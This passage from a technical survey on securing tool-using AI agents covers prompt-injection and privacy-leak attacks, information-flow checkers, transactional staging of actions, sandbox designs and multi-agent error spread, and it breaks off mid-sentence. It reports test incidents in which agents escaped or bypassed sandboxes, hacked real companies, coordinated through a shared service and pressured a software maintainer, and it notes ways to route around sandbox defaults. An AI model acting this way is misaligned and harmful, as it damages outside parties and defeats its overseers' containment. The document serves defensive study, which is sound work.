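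The guarantee therefore applies only to very small changes around one particular prompt. A fraudster replaces an account number with a different one, and the bound does not cover a change that large. Computing the exact value would also take thousands of passes through a large model, so GIF estimates it from a few random probes. GIF can make the estimate as accurate as desired, but with some probability of being wrong. Developers without access to a model's internals can measure a smaller model instead. This worked well in tests, but the proof covers only the smaller model.

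GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in tests on prompt injection and privacy leaks. With its help, a small model matched or outperformed GPT-5.5 at deciding which flows to block, at less than one-eightieth of the cost. But that model still has to make the final decision, because the number of bits is a poor guide to the possible damage, as it is for typed answers.

### Disclosure by omission

An agent can reveal a secret without writing it anywhere. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works for Jane and has information about Mark's mental health. Mark's former wife, Emily, creates a shared page of true and false statements about his health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent treats this as tidying up a document and writes nothing about Mark, but the statements it leaves are the true ones. The attack works only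 if Emily's guesses include the truth.

Shim and colleagues first tried this attack on an agent with detailed privacy instructions. Whenever someone requested private information, the agent had to check their identity, ask the owner for consent and wait. The attack exposed 75.6% of the private items because the agent didn't recognise a clean-up task as a request for information.

Their own system, FlowSeal, makes the check independent of the agent's understanding of the task:

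1. It labels private records according to their owner, using information such as email senders and document permissions.
2. It tracks which records the agent has read, and any new text based on them inherits their restrictions.
3. Software outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows trusted recipients and blocks those on a blacklist.
4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". It does not see the conversation in which the attacker presented the request as routine work.

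The checker gives no reason for blocking, so that its answer reveals as little as possible about the records. In 105 scenarios, each run three times, FlowSeal greatly reduced the share of private items that leaked:

| Attack | Privacy instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting false entries from a page | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Making the request in one channel and collecting the answer in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

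Shim and colleagues report the 43.8% figure as 38.5% elsewhere, but the reduction is large either way. They also tried the deletion attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. The attack exposed 34.7% of the items under an existing defence that only advises the agent, and none under FlowSeal. This smaller test counted only facts that appeared word for word.

FlowSeal's agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the agent with privacy instructions and 75.9% for the best alternative. But when sharing private information was the right thing to do and the owner was willing to consent, it shared the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences in that test. This was mainly because it asked for consent less often. It would be a serious drawback for a company that needs to send private records to its accountant or lawyer.

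The result also depends heavily on the checker. Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every unknown recipient, and the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When they instead let everything through, the leak rate for the shared-page attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. FlowSeal formally guarantees that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE".

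FlowSeal guarantees that the check runs, but a language model still has to judge correctly. Shim and colleagues found that the model sometimes missed paraphrased secrets and blocked messages that merely mentioned a record's name. They did not test prompt injection, although an attacker's text could reach the checker as part of the proposed output. They also point out that an attacker could split a secret across several messages, each of which looks harmless to the checker on its own.

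## Holding actions back until the whole task has been checked

In staging, the system records what each action would do but releases nothing until it has checked the actions together. This lets the checker look at more than one message or tool call at a time.

### Harm that no single call shows

Two banking runs in AgentDojo make the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, and send money. One run pays a supplier already in the transaction list, while the other pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use this pair to show that you can't tell an attack from ordinary work by looking at the final call alone.

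Other harms build up over several actions. A cap of €10,000 per transfer still allows ten transfers of €9,000. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts such a cap with a 24-hour budget for a whole team, which works only if the policy has access to what the team has already spent. In an example from *ChainFuzzer* (2026), an agent searches for a software patch, downloads it, saves it as a script and runs it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they may run an attacker's code. *Mind the GAP* (2026) mentions an agent that queries a patient list and a medication database, both of which it is allowed to use, and combines the results into restricted information.

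A check that remembers earlier calls solves part of this problem without holding anything back. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded GPT-4o runs through such a check. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks but also flagged 44.0% of the 25 harmless runs. When the rule flagged only transfers to accounts missing from earlier account data, it caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. An attacker can tamper with this memory. One planted line that looked like an account record made the rule accept the attacker's account in 94% of the flagged runs. This stopped working once the rule counted only accounts returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made.

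Memory covers only what happened before the call. If the agent pays an invoice and then opens an email in which the supplier warns of forged invoices, the warning comes too late. Staging holds the payment until the whole task has been checked, so the agent reads the warning before the payment goes out.

### How Cordon runs a task

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, treats a whole task as a transaction, the database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In their outage example, the agent summarises logs that contain a secret key for the team's chat channel, and also writes a note on how to fix the fault. Cordon handles the task like this:

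1. It opens a transaction and attaches every tool call to it, even if the task takes several turns.
2. It lets the agent read the logs and records the result as an object that contains a secret.
3. When the agent summarises the logs, Cordon adds a link from the logs to the summary in a graph of what came from what.
4. It writes the note to **shadow state**, a separate version of the files. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody outside the transaction does.
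5. It puts the chat message in an **outbox**, along with its destination, its origins in the graph, its approval status and a key that helps prevent sending it twice.
6. It checks the graph, the file changes, the waiting messages and the agent's permissions together.
7. If the check passes, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the messages. It can also hold one action for a person to approve.

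In step 6, the graph contains the path logs → summary → message. If the channel isn't authorised to receive the secret, the check fails, even if the summary has reworded the secret so that a search for the key would miss it.

Chen and colleagues write the commit condition as:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*T* is the transaction, *C* is again the constraints in force at that moment, *E* is the set of outgoing effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. A transaction may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, all its outgoing effects are still pending, and Cordon can still reverse its local changes.

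Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "valid", which Chen and colleagues define with nine rules. One forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination, and another stops untrusted input from justifying a sensitive file change. The rules depend on the graph, which, like other label trackers, can't record what influenced the model internally. Chen and colleagues don't claim to prove noninterference, and their evaluation doesn't measure how often the graph misses a link.

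### Forty-five risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support, using a commercial agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without a defence, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences, including prompt guards, sandbox policies and output filters, stopped 14 in advance, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 in advance.

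Two cases show why the shadow files help. In one, the agent runs a routine-looking helper command that also adds data to the computer's SSH configuration, which controls remote logins. This change is visible in the shadow files but not in the tool request. In the other case, a clean-up command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes more files than the policy allows. Cordon can count the deletions before any of them reaches the real folder.

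These results show that Cordon works as designed, but they are weak evidence that it beats other defences by 45 to 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. The competing defences were adapters modelled on the originals. The test paired nine types of defence with five risks, so each adapter faced only five workflows. A company would also normally combine several defences. None of the adapters they describe tracks labels as FIDES does. A label check could also have stopped the chat message, because the agent had read private logs that the channel's members weren't cleared to see.

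All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't show how often Cordon blocks harmless work. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used subsets of two ordinary benchmarks. On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference within normal variation. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it scored 100% both times. Cordon evidently didn't interfere with harmless work, although the perfect scores suggest that the Terminal-Bench subset was easy.

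The effect on speed depends on whether the time spent waiting for approval counts:

| | Average task time, with approval wait | Model calls, all workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 |
| Cordon, risky actions approved | 31.35 s | 119 |
| Cordon, risky actions rejected | 23.64 s | 125 |
| Cordon, a mixture of both | 31.12 s | 127 |

Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to cutting off long unsafe runs early, which wouldn't help with a harmless task. Cordon's own work took up 22% to 23% of the running time and would probably still slow harmless tasks. Cordon also copies the working folder before it runs a command, so commands start more slowly in large projects.

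### Waiting for earlier work to finish

Sometimes an action is harmless but premature. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a travel agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation fails, the email should never go out. Their system, Atomix, treats tools differently depending on whether it can delay or reverse their effects:

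| Type of effect | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent gets back | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | At once | The real result | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Easy to delay | Local file change | At commit | Notice that the change is staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | At commit | Notice that the action is queued | Atomix discards the action |

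Atomix decides when to commit by tracking the order of work. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that marks its place in that order. Each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, has a marker called a frontier. The software that coordinates the agents moves the frontier forward once all earlier work on that resource has finished. *T* can commit only when:

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change

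Suppose one agent is cancelling an invoice while another prepares to pay it. If the cancellation came first, the payment waits. Atomix then detects that the invoice has changed since the second agent read it, abandons the payment and schedules a retry based on the new information.

Cordon checks whether an action is right, but Atomix leaves that to developers, who can attach their own check just before commit. Without one, Atomix would release the fraudster's payment as soon as no earlier work on the same resources remained.

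Atomix did well at this narrower aim. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a failed tool, a timeout or a similar problem meant an email should not go out. Atomix released none of them. An agent without transactions sent all 500, and one that relied on compensation sent 400, because a later action can't unsend an email. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in trials where nothing went wrong. Two older techniques matched these results but needed more code for each tool.

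### How long to hold

Holding an action longer gives the check more evidence, but it delays the work and leaves more time for circumstances to change.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, in which a coding agent can read a repository but can only propose changes to it. GitHub holds these changes until the agent has finished. Separate software then drops any type of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes a further scan for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the changes take effect. The agent can't skip these checks by calling a different GitHub tool, because it has no permission to write to the repository.

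In *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), a data-analysis agent commits after each cycle of exploring the data, running code and validating the result, rather than once at the end of the task. Each cycle is its own transaction, so later steps can build on validated results, and failed attempts don't end up in the agent's memory. This suits a long analysis made up of reversible steps. It is riskier for payments, because an early commit could release a transfer before the agent opens an email showing that the transfer is wrong.

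*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when data changes while an action waits. It tested 16 operations on a real database, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. A simple safeguard is to refuse the action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, this version check blocked 80% of the actions. Checking the conditions for the action instead, such as whether an approval still stood, blocked none. Both methods prevented every unsafe write in the main tests.

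The condition check is better only if someone has listed the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their list didn't cover, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. The condition check missed all five, while the version check caught three.

The check also has to be part of the same database operation as the write. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a separate check and the write, unsafe writes went through in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

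Approvals can go out of date too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the agent did, such as running a command with arguments that the user couldn't see.

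Agents rarely notice on their own when an approval or its conditions change during a task. Santos-Grueiro told models to act only while the approval and its conditions still held, then changed one of these mid-task. Without a notice of the change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks with an unauthorised effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25. With a notice, the numbers fell to 0 and 1. But a notice can arrive too late, so the system should check the approval again when it commits the actions.

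After a refusal, the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models on actions that had become unsafe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried after 48.2% of refusals. When they were told which condition had failed and its current value, they retried after 1.6%. A refusal can leak information, so its explanation should include only details the agent is allowed to read.

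### When the next step needs a reply

A held action has no result yet. An agent can usually continue once it's told that an email is queued. But if its next step needs the bank's reference number for a transfer, it can't take that step while the transfer is held, because the number doesn't exist until the bank accepts the transfer.

There are several ways to deal with this:

- **Do something reversible first.** Atomix makes hotel reservations at once, so the agent gets a real confirmation number. But the hotel sees the reservation before the task has passed its checks, and cancelling may cost a fee.
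- **Put the irreversible action last.** The agent can prepare the invoice table and its report before the payment, and ordinary software can add the bank's reference number afterwards.
- **Split the task.** The system checks and releases the first action, then starts a new transaction when the reply arrives. An agent that emails a supplier a question has to work this way, since no answer can come while the question is still in the outbox.

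Splitting the task weakens the protection because nothing the agent learns in the second part can stop an action already released in the first. The system should keep the graph from the first part so that the second check can still trace where its data came from.

### Tools that cannot be staged

Staging works only if the system can detect an effect before it happens and delay it. Some plug-ins change outside services in ways that Cordon can't observe. Cordon either blocks such a plug-in or records that its effect has escaped the transaction. Blocking is safer for any plug-in that can move money.

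Tools that seem only to read can also have effects. Fetching a web page or displaying an image can send a secret to an outside server as part of the requested address. Cordon therefore blocks network access for commands by default and allows only listed servers when a tool needs a connection.

A mistake in a tool's description can undo the protection. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the irreversible email action, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Developers therefore need to test these descriptions, especially after a tool changes.

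Even correctly staged actions may not all succeed. If a task ends with two bank transfers and the second fails, the first has already gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software outside the banks can't prevent this unless the banks offer a way to commit both transfers together. Atomix stops after repeated failures and records which actions went through.

### The payment in the outbox

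To process the supplier's invoice, the company could run both agents inside one transaction. The new row in the invoice table and the note about the supplier would go into shadow state, and the transfer would wait in the outbox. Before releasing the transfer, ordinary software would look up the supplier named on the invoice in the company's register and compare the account numbers.

This comparison can catch all three versions of the wrong number:

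| How the number went wrong | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|
| A fraudster sent it by email | The register has a different number for this supplier |
| The model read the wrong row | The number belongs to another supplier |
| The model added an outdated number to the register | The number is only in the shadow copy, not in the real register |

To catch the second version, the software has to look up the supplier using details from the invoice itself, such as the tax number, not the row the model chose. To catch the third, it has to use the register as it was before the task began. If it reads the shadow copy, it will confirm the payment against the model's own addition.

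If the numbers don't match, the transfer stays in the outbox while the bookkeeper phones the supplier. An approval should cover only this amount and this account. If the bookkeeper rejects the payment, the system discards the transfer, the table row and the note, so the wrong number isn't reused for next month's invoice.

A gap remains at the moment of release because the register and the bank are separate systems, so the company can't compare the numbers and make the transfer in a single database operation. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro proposes a permission that names the exact action, expires quickly and works only once. The receiving service uses up the permission as it carries out the action. If the bank doesn't support this, the company can repeat the comparison immediately before sending the transfer, which leaves only a short time for something to change.

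## Running an agent's code and commands in a sandbox

A system can hold back a script's changes only if the script has no other way to reach the real files or the network. A sandbox closes off those other ways. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes it as a controlled and restricted environment for running code, useful for software from untrustworthy sources. Agents are harder to confine than a downloaded game because they need privileges to do their work. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) calls it a delicate balance to restrict an agent's permissions while letting it take many privileged actions.

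Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A sandbox limits that damage. In the invoice example, it could restrict which folders the office agent's script can read and change, which other running programs the script can affect, and which network addresses it can contact.

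It can also keep credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, away from the script. Anthropic points out that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox it never entered, whether the attempt comes from an attacker, a careless user or the model itself. The agent may still need to use an account, so Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a go-between for Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud:

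1. The code in the sandbox gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network requests.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example to make sure the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch of a project.
3. The proxy adds the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub.

Microsoft took a similar approach with Azure SRE Agent. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review limited the agent's autonomy and permanent credentials increased the risk, so the company moved control from the model to the software around it.

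### What a sandbox shares with the computer

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important part they can share is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests for files, memory and network connections. A flaw in a shared kernel may let code escape the sandbox.

| Kind | Example | What the sandbox has of its own | What it shares with the host |
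|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Seatbelt (macOS), bubblewrap (Linux) | Rules about what the code may reach | The kernel, and all files that the rules allow |
| Container | Docker | A file system and a separate view of running programs | The kernel, and any folders the user connects |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | A program that handles most kernel requests itself | The kernel, but for a smaller range of requests |
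| Small virtual machine | Firecracker | A kernel and virtual hardware | The physical hardware, and any folders the user connects |

The lower rows better fit Anderson's requirement that a checkpoint be small enough to test, because a user-space kernel or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) puts a narrower layer between the agent's code and the host.

Stronger separation usually takes more work to set up and longer to start. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as minimal or low for operating-system restrictions, medium or higher for containers and high for virtual machines. Anthropic compares the runtime overhead of its own products without giving figures. Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay, claude.ai has to start a container (with gVisor), and the desktop assistant Claude Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine. The difference matters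 most to a system that starts a fresh sandbox for every command, since an agent that works in one virtual machine for an afternoon boots it only once.

Virtual machines caused other problems for Anthropic. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside one, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no working agent to ask for help. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only the code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

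### How Claude Code confines a command

Claude Code works on a developer's own computer, where it can otherwise do most of what the developer can. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, and is off by default. With the sandbox on, a shell command runs like this:

1. Claude Code starts the command under the operating system's restrictions.
2. The operating system checks the command's attempts to use files. By default, the command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read files much more widely, unless the user blocks certain paths.
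3. If the command starts another program, the same restrictions apply to that program and to anything it starts in turn.
4. The command can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested domain with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and normally asks the user about a new one.

The inheritance in step 3 is a large advantage over checking a command's text. A request to run a project's tests looks harmless, but the tests may start a script that deletes files. Someone who approves the request sees only the first command, whereas the operating system restricts that command and everything it starts. Keeping the proxy outside the sandbox protects its rules from the code running inside.

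File and network limits depend on each other. "Beyond permission prompts" explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could read the user's login keys and send them out. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. According to Anthropic's documentation, this escape is possible because a command could change a settings file or a program that later runs with more access. Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits while keeping the network limits, but the documentation recommends this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access. A downloaded project can't switch off the file limits through its own settings.

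Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks a folder for sandboxed commands, the file-reading tool can still open it, and the command allowlist doesn't restrict the web tool. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

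Some defaults favour convenience over protection:

| Situation | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing | Commands run without it | Claude Code refuses to start |
| A command fails inside the sandbox | The agent may ask to run it outside | Claude Code ignores such requests |
| The user has already approved this type of command | The approval also covers a retry outside the sandbox | A separate rule makes Claude Code ask again |

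An over-eager model could use the second default to get around a block, although the user or a classifier normally reviews the retry. A company that relies on the sandbox should therefore change these settings and test the result. The documentation suggests having the agent try some forbidden actions. Typing the same commands into Claude Code directly is a poor test, because those commands usually run outside the sandbox.

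### Eighty-four per cent fewer prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, shell command and network request. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced these prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside it largely without asking.

But the figure only counts interruptions, so an agent with no restrictions and no prompts would achieve a 100% reduction. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how many harmful changes happened inside the project folder, or whether users judged the remaining prompts any better. It also covers only one product on developers' computers, and the reduction might be far smaller for an office agent that constantly needs access to new websites.

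### Failures around the barrier

In Anthropic's account of what went wrong in its own products, the standard components, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, held. The failures came from software Anthropic had built around them and from data that left by permitted routes.

Three of the reported flaws let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. When a developer opened a downloaded project, Claude Code read its settings before asking "Do you trust this folder?" In the most direct case, the settings could contain a command that ran at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading project settings. The lesson for other designers is to treat local project files as cautiously as requests from the internet.

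Another failure involved no software flaw. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so filters that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, and an integrity label would have marked it as trusted. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak.

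An allowlist can let data out even when the proxy enforces it correctly. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to function, so its allowlist included their address. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address, rather than as a judgement that the address is safe.

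Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. There it has the information it needs to check requests, but it is on the same side of the main barrier as the agent's code.

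These cases also qualify the earlier claim in "Beyond permission prompts" that sandboxing would fully isolate even a successful prompt injection. "Choose a sandbox environment" warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several organisations found that agents under test had acted against real outside systems. These cases show three ways containment can fail. The agents were doing cybersecurity exercises without the safeguards that released models usually have, so we can't infer from them how often an office agent would do the same.

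| Who ran or commissioned the test | How the agents got internet access | Condition of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited previously unknown flaws | Present but flawed |
| Anthropic | A testing partner's setup left a connection open by mistake | Missing |
| Meta | A testing company's setup left a connection open by mistake | Missing |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The testers allowed it | Left open on purpose |

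OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. The sandboxes could reach one shared internal service, which supplied software packages. Agents found flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to look for answers to their exercises.

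OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately, but they used the package service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Lampson described this kind of leak in 1973.

The barrier's failure lasted because other defences were missing. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. The company estimates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since added network controls that should prevent one compromised service from opening a route to the internet, and it now uses its own models to test the barriers continuously.

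The same agents ran code on Modal, which rents out sandboxes. Willison quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that Modal's isolation had held. A customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code in that customer's sandboxes. So one incident can involve both a flawed barrier and someone else's misconfiguration.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. Its prompts had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing partner, had left a connection open. Claude therefore did not have to defeat a barrier before it broke into real companies' systems, which it did using basic techniques. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

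Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it changed its assessment, concluding that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that the intended isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The main strength of a sandbox is that its protection doesn't depend on whether a model misunderstood its situation or ignored the evidence.

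Meta had a similar case. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape.

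AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents were deliberately given open internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, because the internet access they already had was enough to take these actions.

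Each type of failure needs a different fix. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped in Anthropic's or Meta's tests, where someone needed to check whether the connection was closed. Configuration mistakes like these may also be more common than broken barriers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a search of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox to reach outside resources, but did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these incidents compromised an outside system.

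The same post admits that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

- Run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and check this before every test.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
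- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other routes.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that there is no access, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the run as it happens and end it if the agent goes outside its limits.

### Is a better sandbox enough?

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, uses the OpenAI incident to examine this question. Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and presents the post mainly as refereeing other people's arguments. A passage that Willison quotes contains the central worry, which is that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another. It goes roughly like this:

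1. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but could leave messages in a shared package service.
2. Those messages changed what other agents did.
3. A computer worm needs a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the message on.
4. Personal agents share email, chat and documents, which could carry such messages just as the package service did.

Harmful instructions could therefore spread from one agent to the next even if every agent were in a working sandbox. Green also mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but adds that nobody has yet seen one in the wild. The argument shows that the ingredients for a worm exist, but not that one would spread far among real agents with filters and label checks.

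Other writers on sandboxing and the incident put more emphasis on the quality of the barrier. *Agent Sandboxing*, by OpenHands, a company with a product to sell, argues that the safest design gives an agent no outgoing network path, not even through a proxy, and has it install software from a private copy of the packages it needs. In the forum post *deepy's shortform*, deepy recommends combining gVisor with a hypervisor, since breaking out of both is much harder than finding a flaw in a proxy service. deepy shares Green's concern about agents coordinating through shared services, but argues that designers can largely prevent this by making the services read-only.

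That works for software packages, which an agent only needs to download, but not for email or chat, because an agent that can't send messages can't do the job. People therefore disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Strict isolation suits an agent taking a test or compiling code, while Green's argument applies best to an assistant that deals with other people.

Even for isolated work, the strength of the barrier is uncertain. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a security researcher who tested GPT-5.6-Cyber against a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Anthropic found that standard components held, but it was describing failures in ordinary products, whereas the researcher was testing a model chosen for its ability to attack. Anthropic has since asked its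 own unreleased models to try to escape its virtual machines. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Without published tests of each product against capable models, buyers can judge a sandbox by little more than its type of isolation.

### Permitted channels and the supplier payment

The company could run the office agent's script in a sandbox where the invoice table is writable, the supplier register is read-only and the internet is unavailable. These limits apply whatever caused the bad output, because the operating system checks only what the code tries to do. A script that a fraudster influenced couldn't send the register to an outside server, and a script with a mistake couldn't delete the bookkeeper's files. If the agent's file tools were subject to the same limits, a model that overstepped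 its task couldn't add an outdated account number to the register.

The payment to the wrong account would still go through in a sandbox, because no step breaks a rule about files, programs, addresses or credentials. The script has permission to write to the invoice table, and the table accepts wrong numbers. The office agent has permission to message the payment agent, which has permission to contact the bank. Removing the bank from the allowlist would stop the wrong payment, but it would also stop every correct one.

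The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what the agent may do with it. In its example, a gym's agent was limited in which booking service it could call, but not in whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to the person it is for, the exact resource and the conditions that must hold. For the invoice, that would mean permission to pay a stated amount to the supplier's registered account. CoSAI also requires that authority never grow when one agent delegates to another, so the office agent couldn't give the payment agent permission to pay an account that the bookkeeper had not authorised.

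## Checks between agents

A sandbox has to leave the channel between the office agent and the payment agent open, so protection there depends on checking the messages. Agents rarely check them on their own. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that they often treat each other's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals. If the office agent writes that a supplier has changed its bank details, the payment agent may accept this as fact, even though the only source is a fraudster's email.

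### How one wrong claim spreads

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a local error becomes a shared belief. Agents build on one another's outputs and store and reuse unverified claims, and repetition makes a claim look better supported. Suppose the company also has a reporting agent that copies the wrong account number from the payment agent into a monthly summary. When the office agent reads the summary, its own mistake appears to have independent support.

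In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents, to measure how far it spread. They counted an agent as affected if its output stated the claim or relied on it. By the end, every agent was affected in five of the six frameworks, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality tester.

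That result is partly due to the notice's placement in the first agent's own system instructions. A bare false claim that arrived through ordinary inputs was much less likely to reach the final result. In the LangChain framework, it did so in at most 3.3% of runs. When the attacker added a phrase such as "per company policy", the figure rose to between 85% and 97%, depending on the type of task.

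How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs the other agents, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that started with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A company that can check only some messages should therefore start with the coordinator's. It should also check early, because later steps build on the error. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9.

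### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose each affected agent messages four others, and 40% of those adopt the error. Each case then causes

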